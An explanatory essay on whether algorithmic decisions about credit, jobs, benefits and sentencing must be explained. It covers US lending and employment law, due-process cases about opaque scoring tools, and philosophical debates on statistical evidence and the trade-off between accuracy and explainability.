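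Lenders also have a defence for inadvertent errors, such as a printing fault or computer malfunction, if they had reasonable procedures to prevent them. A notice that gave the wrong reasons because the software crashed might qualify. The defence seems less likely to cover a lender that deliberately chose an explanation tool and never tested it.

The CFPB shares enforcement with state attorneys general, bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission, whose powers over lenders depend on the company and the law involved.

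### What changed in July 2026

Until July 21, 2026, Regulation B recognised two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. The CFPB removed disparate impact, which Regulation B called the "effects test".

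Suppose the invented lender refuses 18% of applicants born abroad and 4% of everyone else, mostly because people who moved recently have short credit histories. Under the old test, the applicants could begin a claim with those two refusal rates, without explaining the model or showing that anyone meant to exclude them. The lender then had to show that its rule served a legitimate business need, and could still lose if another method would meet that need about as well with less harm. Model multiplicity made the search for another method important, because an equally accurate model might refuse fewer people born abroad.

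The new text recognises a claim against a neutral factor only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis. If a model learned its own patterns, there may be no such intention to find. Nobody at the lender decided to use credit history as a stand-in for national origin, and an unreadable model leaves fewer signs of what its developers knew. A lender's inability to explain its model may therefore help it under the new test, whereas under the old one it might have made the gap in refusals hard to justify.

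The notice won't fill this gap, because "length of credit history" is a true reason that doesn't show whom it mostly affects, and only the lender has the data to find out.

NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms that the change leaves the rules on refusal notices and record-keeping as they were. Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims about mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows such claims. Some states also allow them for other loans. Courts can also disagree with the CFPB about what ECOA means. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington to overturn the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed on October 29.

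Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. ECOA protects anyone who relies in good faith on an official rule, so lenders that follow the new rule have some protection from ECOA claims if a court later strikes it down. That protection does not extend to claims under state law.

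In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general about its lending models. One model used the default rate at the college an applicant had attended, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest gave rejected applicants inaccurate reasons for their rejection. Because the case settled, no court tested these allegations or decided how accurate the reasons had to be.

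### What an employer must say

American employers have no general duty to tell applicants why they were rejected. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice if the employer relied on a background or credit report, but an employer that scores a CV with its own model may not have to explain a rejection. The need for a reason usually arises when someone sues for discrimination.

In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court set out how such a case proceeds when there is no direct evidence of bias:

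1. The worker shows facts that suggest discrimination, for example that they were qualified and belong to a protected group, and that the employer rejected them and kept looking.
2. The employer produces evidence of a lawful reason for the decision, which must be "clear and reasonably specific".
3. The worker tries to prove that this reason is a pretext for discrimination.

The second step is fairly easy for most employers, because they don't have to persuade the court that their stated reason was true. But the reason must be clear enough to give the worker a fair chance of disproving it. If the employer gives no reason and the court believes the worker's evidence, the worker wins.

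*Figueroa v. Pompeo*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2019, shows how an employer can fail at this step. Richard Figueroa, a Hispanic officer in the US Foreign Service, alleged that the State Department had repeatedly denied him promotion because of his national origin. The department explained that selection boards ranked candidates against written criteria and had ranked others higher. The court held that this explanation was too vague. The department had to explain how the boards applied the criteria to Figueroa, because otherwise he could not show that its explanation was false. The court revived his claim of deliberate discrimination, though he lost a separate claim of disparate impact.

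An employer that can offer only a score is in a similar position. Suppose it rejects an applicant because a hiring model gave her 61 points and the cutoff was 70. The employer could argue that this is more specific than a board's ranking, because she can check whether it hired anyone else with 61 points. But if nobody can say what the points measure or why she received 61, she cannot challenge the judgement behind them. Under *Figueroa*, she has the better argument, since the department in that case also had a ranking and a list of criteria, and lacked only an explanation of how the criteria led to the ranking. The employer would be much safer if it could show which qualifications lowered her score.

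The applicant still has to complete the first step. If nothing suggests discrimination, the employer can reject her based on an unexplained score without ever having to give a reason. She might also bring a disparate impact claim. In employment, such claims rest on an act of Congress, which the CFPB can't change. The employer would then have to show that the model measures something the job requires, so evidence of the model's accuracy would matter more than an explanation of her score.

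### Houston's teachers

The Constitution also bars public bodies from taking away someone's liberty or property without due process, which usually includes notice of the reasons and a fair chance to respond. "Property" can include a job that the government may end only for good cause, or a benefit that someone is legally entitled to. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government.

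The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared students' test results with its predictions and attributed the difference to their teacher. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. The district did not check the calculations either. Correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's, so the district did not rerun the analysis when someone found a mistake.

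A teachers' union and several teachers sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let their procedural claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure that their scores were correct. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its method, reasoning that if a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to stop using it for such decisions.

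The judge rejected the teachers' other main argument, that the scores were too unreliable to use at all. On that question, a public body needs only a rational basis for its policy, which is an easy standard to meet. The district could therefore use an imperfect measure, but not one that teachers could not check. The case settled later that year, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 in legal fees.

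### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's health department used a formula to set individual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. These adults received care at home or in the community through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. When some budgets fell sharply, the notices people received did not explain why. The department at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

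The people affected sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. In 2015, an appeals court upheld an order blocking cuts until the department gave better notice. Once the formula came out in the lawsuit, the plaintiffs' lawyers could show that it was unsound. Its developers had discarded about two-thirds of their original records because of errors and missing information. In 2016, the federal trial court ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable that using it violated due process. It also found the notices and the appeals process inadequate, since people could not effectively contest a figure without knowing how the department had reached it. The department later settled and agreed to develop a new method.

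The Idaho formula was simple enough to write down, but its secrecy had kept people from seeing its flaws. The court objected to both the tool and the notices, and these problems require separate remedies. The formula was built on bad data and needed correcting, and the notices needed to tell people why their budgets had fallen.

### Why Eric Loomis lost

The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a different result in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. In sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge referred to a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The company that made COMPAS would not reveal how the software weighed the facts about him. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced individually and on accurate information.

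The court allowed judges to use COMPAS, but a score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must have other reasons for the sentence. Reports must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders, and that some studies have raised questions about how the tool treats minorities. The court found that Loomis could check the answers and public records used for his score, and that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. In 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

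The rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because Houston could end a contract based on the score itself, whereas the Wisconsin court accepted that Loomis's sentence rested on other grounds. But Loomis could not tell from checking the inputs whether COMPAS had weighed them properly, and the same problem troubled the judge in Houston. The Wisconsin decision also relies heavily on judges being able to set a score aside. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a warning helps when it identifies what is unusual about the case. The Wisconsin warnings are general, so a judge can't tell from them whether a particular score is wrong or how much to discount it.

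For a benefits agency, the Houston and Idaho cases are more relevant, because the model's output may determine what someone receives. A caseworker who can state the reasons for a cut and show the claimant how to check them is in a much stronger legal position than one who has only the output. *Loomis* helps the agency only if the caseworker has independent reasons for the decision. None of these cases applies to the private lender.

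### Colorado's next step

Some states have begun to extend the duty to give reasons beyond credit. Colorado's AI act of 2024 covered important decisions about jobs, housing, insurance, health care and public services as well as loans. Its original text would have let someone harmed by a decision learn the principal reasons, how much the AI system contributed, and what kinds of data it used. They could also have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review if technically feasible. A rejected job applicant would have received more information than federal law gives a refused borrower.

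Lawmakers postponed the act before it took effect and have since rewritten it in SB 26-189, which is due to apply from January 1, 2027. An employer or lender that based its notices on the 2024 text will need to check them against the new version.

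## Is proven accuracy enough to justify a decision about one person?

Even when a lender meets every legal duty to give reasons, an applicant can object that they were refused because of what other people did. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about this kind of objection for decades, mostly through imaginary court cases in which the only evidence is a percentage.

### Percentages in court

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether one spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The organisers sue A for the price of admission. Civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely true than false, and the probability that A didn't pay is 50.1%, so the organisers should win. By the same reasoning, they should win against every other spectator and collect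 a second payment from the 499 who had already paid.

The best-known puzzle comes from a 1941 accident in which a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car and didn't stop. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company ran a bus line on that street. The state's highest court held that "mathematical chances" were not enough to make the company liable. Martin Smith's *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* discusses this case and a simplified version in which the Blue Bus company owns 90% of the buses in the area. Holding Blue Bus liable because of its market share seems unjust, yet a court would accept an eyewitness's testimony, even though eyewitnesses may well be wrong more than 10% of the time.

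The discomfort remains even when the percentage is higher. In another of Smith's examples, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that only one of them paid. Joe, one of the 100, is 99% likely to be a thief, but Smith thinks convicting him on that basis would be a serious wrong. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues instead that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction.

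In 1992, the psychologist Gary Wells gave mock jurors a case in which a bus kills a dog and the dog's colour-blind owner sues the Blue Bus company (described in Tripp, 2010, *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*). Some jurors read that the company ran 80% of the buses on that road. Others read that an attendant at a nearby weigh station had logged a blue bus ten minutes earlier, and that the attendant's log was right 80% of the time. Both groups thought Blue Bus was probably responsible, and their estimates were similar, but the jurors who read about the attendant were far more likely to find the company liable.

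Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) tried to explain the same effect in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*. According to Tripp, they found that jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion about the bus as readily as a human witness's, so a preference for human testimony doesn't explain the effect. The best-supported explanation was that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine that the company is innocent, but this accounted for only part of the effect.

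Loan officers may react differently from mock jurors in a case about a dog. If they react the same way, a lender could make refusals easier to approve just by showing officers "high risk" instead of "14 in 100 similar borrowers defaulted".

### What a bare percentage lacks

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that a bare percentage has no causal connection to what happened. Her example is a taxi accident in a town where Red Cab runs six of every ten cabs. A witness who saw a red cab would supply a causal connection, because the cab's colour would explain what the witness saw. So would a drunken party for Red Cab's drivers that evening, which could explain the accident, or a red cab hitting a parked car four blocks away soon afterwards with a driver who seemed drunk, since that driver's drunkenness could explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis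 explains nothing about the accident, so a court that relied on it would be right only by luck.

The applicant's 14% score seems to combine both kinds of evidence. If losing a job caused the missed payment and would also cause a default, the missed payment is like the second crash. The short credit history is more like a market share, because it puts the applicant in a group that defaults more often without identifying anything that would make this person default. The loan officer can't use the model to tell the two kinds of evidence apart.

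*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) proposes a different test, called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. The paper compares two people who believe that their lottery ticket has lost. One relies on odds of a million to one, and the other has checked the winning numbers in a newspaper. Even if both have the same chance of being wrong, only the second seems to know that the ticket lost. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same. Likewise, if another company's bus had caused the accident, an eyewitness would probably not have blamed Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still own most of the buses.

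The lender's evidence is sensitive to whether the applicant missed a payment, but not to whether they will default. If the applicant had paid on time, the record would probably show that, and the score would be 6%. An applicant with the same record who will repay the loan still scores 14%, unless whatever makes them repay would also have changed the record.

Smith objects that a court can't tell whether its evidence is sensitive. A witness with a grudge might have blamed Blue Bus whichever bus was involved, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge can reasonably believe the witness. Suppose instead that Joe stole a television on impulse when he saw the looting. If he hadn't, he would have gone home without one, and there would be no evidence against him. The statistics would then be sensitive to his guilt, but convicting him because of them would still be wrong.

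Smith proposes asking whether a mistake would call for an explanation. If the eyewitness is wrong, there must be a reason, such as a lie, a hallucination or a false logo on the bus. An error based on market share needs no explanation, because one bus in ten belongs to another company. Smith accepts the controversial consequence that this standard would rule out convictions based only on a DNA match from a database search, because an innocent person could match by chance.

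No statistical prediction of default meets Smith's standard. Even if 99% of people with a certain record defaulted, nobody would need to explain why one of them repaid. An entry for a missed payment does meet it, because if the entry is false, somebody made a mistake or tampered with the file.

### Do standards for blame apply to loans?

If every decision had to pass these tests, hardly anyone could act on a forecast. For example, a hospital couldn't give its last intensive care bed to the patient with the highest predicted risk of dying without it. Enoch and colleagues tentatively suggest that allocating resources and taking precautions may not require the kind of evidence that blaming someone does.

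Thomson's argument helps explain why. She points out that saying "I know this is true" invites others to rely on it, and so calls for stronger grounds than saying "this is highly probable". A jury that finds someone guilty states that the person committed the crime, and punishment follows. The hospital needs to claim only that one patient's risk is higher than another's, and the lender only that about 14% of similar borrowers default, which can be true even if this applicant would have repaid.

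The same kind of model can support an accusation. If a platform suspends a driver because a model estimates a 95% chance of fraud, it is treating the driver as a fraudster, so the driver can reasonably ask for evidence of something they did.

Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitive evidence for its own sake. They ask readers which legal system they would want for their children: one that convicts only on sensitive evidence, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second. They distrust statistics in court for a practical reason. Suppose 98% of a stadium crowd got in without paying, and courts convict spectators on that figure. A spectator will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one.

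This argument applies well to lending. When a lender counts missed payments, people have a reason to pay on time. They have no such reason when the lender counts the default rate at an applicant's college, as the student lender Earnest allegedly did, because one person's payments barely change that rate. Two inputs could therefore predict default equally well even though applicants can benefit from their own good conduct under only one.

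### The case for accuracy

The strongest arguments for relying on accuracy come from medicine. Buijsman (2026) reviews them in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* before arguing for requiring explainability. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors have often used effective treatments without a theory of why they work. London argues that when doctors don't understand the underlying causes, it is a mistake to put explainability ahead of accuracy, because the lost accuracy leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

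Suppose 100 people in a screening programme have cancer. An opaque model finds 90 of them and a readable model finds 80, with the same number of false alarms. If the hospital chooses the readable model, ten more people go home with undetected cancer, and being able to explain the model's mistakes does little for them.

Durán and Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors can be justified in trusting a model's results if they come from a reliable process. A doctor could trust a chemotherapy dose, for example, without knowing how the system calculated it. Besides a good test score, they expect developers to use sound methods and draw on expert knowledge, and the system to be properly maintained. Buijsman gives the example of a model that predicts criminality from photographs of faces. Even if it did well in a test, it would fail this standard, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable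 sign of criminality.

Detecting discrimination may not require explanations either. In a 2020 paper that Buijsman discusses, Krishnan argues that an organisation can find bias by comparing outcomes across groups, and can often correct it without understanding the model.

Reliability alone doesn't justify the loan officer's refusals. A reliable dosing system gives most patients the right dose, but the lender's model is reliable at estimating risk. Most applicants refused at a score of 14% would have repaid, so the lender also has to defend its policy of turning them away.

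Buijsman connects the case for accuracy with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial sometimes convicts an innocent person, but it is still a just procedure if it reaches the right result often enough. Whether the lender's procedure meets that standard depends on what counts as the right result. The procedure almost always succeeds if the right result is to refuse everyone whose estimated risk is above 10%, but most of its refusals are wrong if the right result is to refuse people who would default.

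### Are people any easier to explain?

Critics of explanation requirements often argue that people can't fully explain their decisions either. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a blog post from an American law firm, asks whether a loan officer who refuses a mortgage knows everything that influenced her. Her view of the economy or a vague doubt about the applicant's side income may have played a part. A law firm that hires a student can mention good grades and a strong interview, but it can't calculate how much the student's body language or knowledge of Arabic counted.

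Debevoise argues that most AI decisions can already be explained about as well as human ones. It distinguishes an explanation of a model's inner workings, which isn't available for a large language model, from an explanation of the main factors behind a decision. People usually give only the main factors when they explain their own decisions, and United States credit law requires no more from lenders.

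This is a good reason not to demand a full account of the model's calculations. But the comparison holds only if someone can identify the main factors correctly. Debevoise itself warns that a language model's account of its own reasons is almost certainly inaccurate, and Blattner and Spiess found that some explanation tools for credit models did little better than chance.

A loan officer can also answer questions. If an applicant asks whether she considered their new job, she may realise that she didn't and change her mind, which a list of factors can't do. A flaw in the model can also affect every applicant, while one officer's prejudice affects only the applications she handles. And because people can be hard to understand, institutions already make them keep records, give reasons and face appeals. The weakness of human explanations is at least as good a reason for having those safeguards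 as for dropping them for models.

### The case for explanation

In 2022, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended a right to explanation based on what she calls informed self-advocacy. She argues that people need to understand the rules that affect them so that they can plan, and to know how a decision was made so that they can get mistakes corrected. An applicant who knows that a second missed payment would count heavily can pay that bill first, and one who learns why they were refused can dispute the reasons.

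On this view, people are owed explanations even if the explanations would not change the outcomes. Buijsman cites similar arguments by other philosophers. Vaassen holds that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Lazar argues that organisations that use AI to exercise power over people must justify that power, even when they use it for the common good.

Buijsman accepts these procedural reasons and adds an argument about outcomes, addressed to defenders of accuracy. The accuracy of the final decision can differ from the model's, because a person usually makes that decision. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people working alone were 55.5% accurate at spotting deceptive hotel reviews. With advice from a model that was 86% accurate, they scored 53.9%, because they kept their own answer 72% of the time when they disagreed with the model. Dell'Acqua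 found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters. Those given a model with 85% accuracy made worse decisions than those given one with 75% accuracy, apparently because they put in less effort.

These experiments show that a model's accuracy can be lost in use, but not that explanations would preserve it. Buijsman acknowledges that counterfactuals and lists of influential factors have made little or no difference in most studies. He argues that these tools haven't yet given people a real understanding of the models. He also points to a few experiments, including the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations that made checking easier did help. That is plausible, but it means part of the case rests on explanations that developers can't yet provide for most complex models.

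Buijsman's argument about correcting mistakes is stronger. An applicant can accept every fact in the file and still dispute the reasoning, for example by arguing that one missed payment shouldn't count so heavily against someone with a short credit history. But they can only argue this if they know the missed payment counted heavily. Publishing a model's purpose, error rates and known biases would help people challenge the whole system, but not the decision in their own case.

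### Using an opaque model for something else

Buijsman doesn't conclude that organisations should stop using opaque models. He wants people to be able to explain the final decision without referring to the model, and gives three examples of how to arrange this:

- A model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. Doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand.
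- In a Swedish breast screening study, one radiologist and one AI system examined each woman's images independently. If either suspected cancer, she was called back for more tests.
- A health insurer described by Zerilli and colleagues lets a model approve claims automatically. Employees examine all the others without AI assistance, and they end up paying many of them.

In the insurer's case, nobody needs the approved claims explained, and every refusal comes from an employee who can give reasons. Buijsman would avoid systems like the hypothetical lender's, which recommend the final decision and leave a person to check it.

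The lender could copy the insurer. Out of every 1,000 applicants, the model would approve the 940 who score below 10%, and officers would decide the other 60 without seeing their scores. This would be fairly cheap. Even if the officers approved all 60, the lender would lose an average of $40 on each, or $2,400 in total, compared with the $46,000 it earns on the other 940. Paying officers $30 an hour to spend half an hour on each file would add $900.

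But the arrangement works less well for loans than for insurance claims. An employee can check a claim against the terms of the policy to see whether it qualifies. A loan officer can check the missed payment, but no document shows whether the applicant will repay. An officer who refuses a loan can explain the decision either by citing past borrowers, which relies on statistics again, or by using personal judgement, which may be less accurate. The officers would also soon learn that every file they received had failed the model's test, so they would know roughly what the score was without seeing it.

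The model still determines who gets an easy approval. If it sends immigrants to the officers more often than other applicants, the immigrants face more delay and scrutiny even when the officers treat every file fairly.

### What the disagreement turns on

The case for requiring an explanation is weak in cancer screening, which is the best example for people who think proven accuracy is enough. The patient wants the disease found, and a follow-up test can settle whether the model was right. To decide whether to have that test, patients still need to know the risks of having it and of going without it, but doctors can explain those risks without explaining the model.

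A false accusation of fraud is the best example of why accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a platform investigates 1,000 honest drivers. An opaque model would wrongly suspend 10 of them, and human investigators would wrongly suspend 20. If the investigators' written reasons help 15 of the 20 prove the mistake, but only two of the model's 10 can do so, five drivers stay suspended under the investigators and eight under the model. If written reasons help only 10 of the 20, the model does better, because 10 drivers stay suspended under the investigators.

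Part of the disagreement is therefore factual, and an organisation could settle that part by counting the errors that remain after appeals. If the opaque model still makes fewer errors, a philosophical disagreement remains. Enoch and colleagues' choice of legal system favours using the model despite its opacity. For Vredenburgh, the eight drivers would still have a complaint, because they lost their work and could not answer the charge.

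How serious that complaint is depends on the decision:

| | Recall after cancer screening | Refusal of a loan | Suspension for fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful mistake | Missing a cancer | Depends on whose losses count | Suspending an honest driver |
| Consent | The patient agreed to screening | The applicant asked for a loan but didn't choose the model | The driver may depend on the work |
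| Power to contest | A further test can prove the model wrong | The applicant can dispute the records, but not what other borrowers did | The driver needs to know the alleged conduct |
| What the decision expresses | A risk | A risk | A judgement of the person |

High stakes make both inaccurate decisions and unexplained ones more harmful, so they don't favour either side on their own. Thomson's comparison of losses is more useful. She argues that people need firmer grounds for acting on a claim when wrongly acting on it would do much more harm than wrongly failing to act. Courts demand strong evidence because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, while a doctor can order a test even when cancer is fairly unlikely, since an unnecessary test is usually less harmful than a missed cancer.

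A wrongful refusal costs the lender $100 in lost profit and a default costs it $900, so it can refuse people on weak evidence. But these figures leave out the harm to the applicant, who might lose a home or have to borrow at a much higher rate. The lender has chosen a cutoff that protects its own money, and the model's accuracy can't show that this cutoff weighs the lender's losses fairly against the applicant's.

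Consent is also weaker if the applicant has no other lender to turn to. When one lender refuses a 14% risk, another may accept it. If every lender uses the same model and cutoff, the applicant can't borrow at all, and the refusal begins to work like a judgement of the person, even though each lender is only avoiding a risk.
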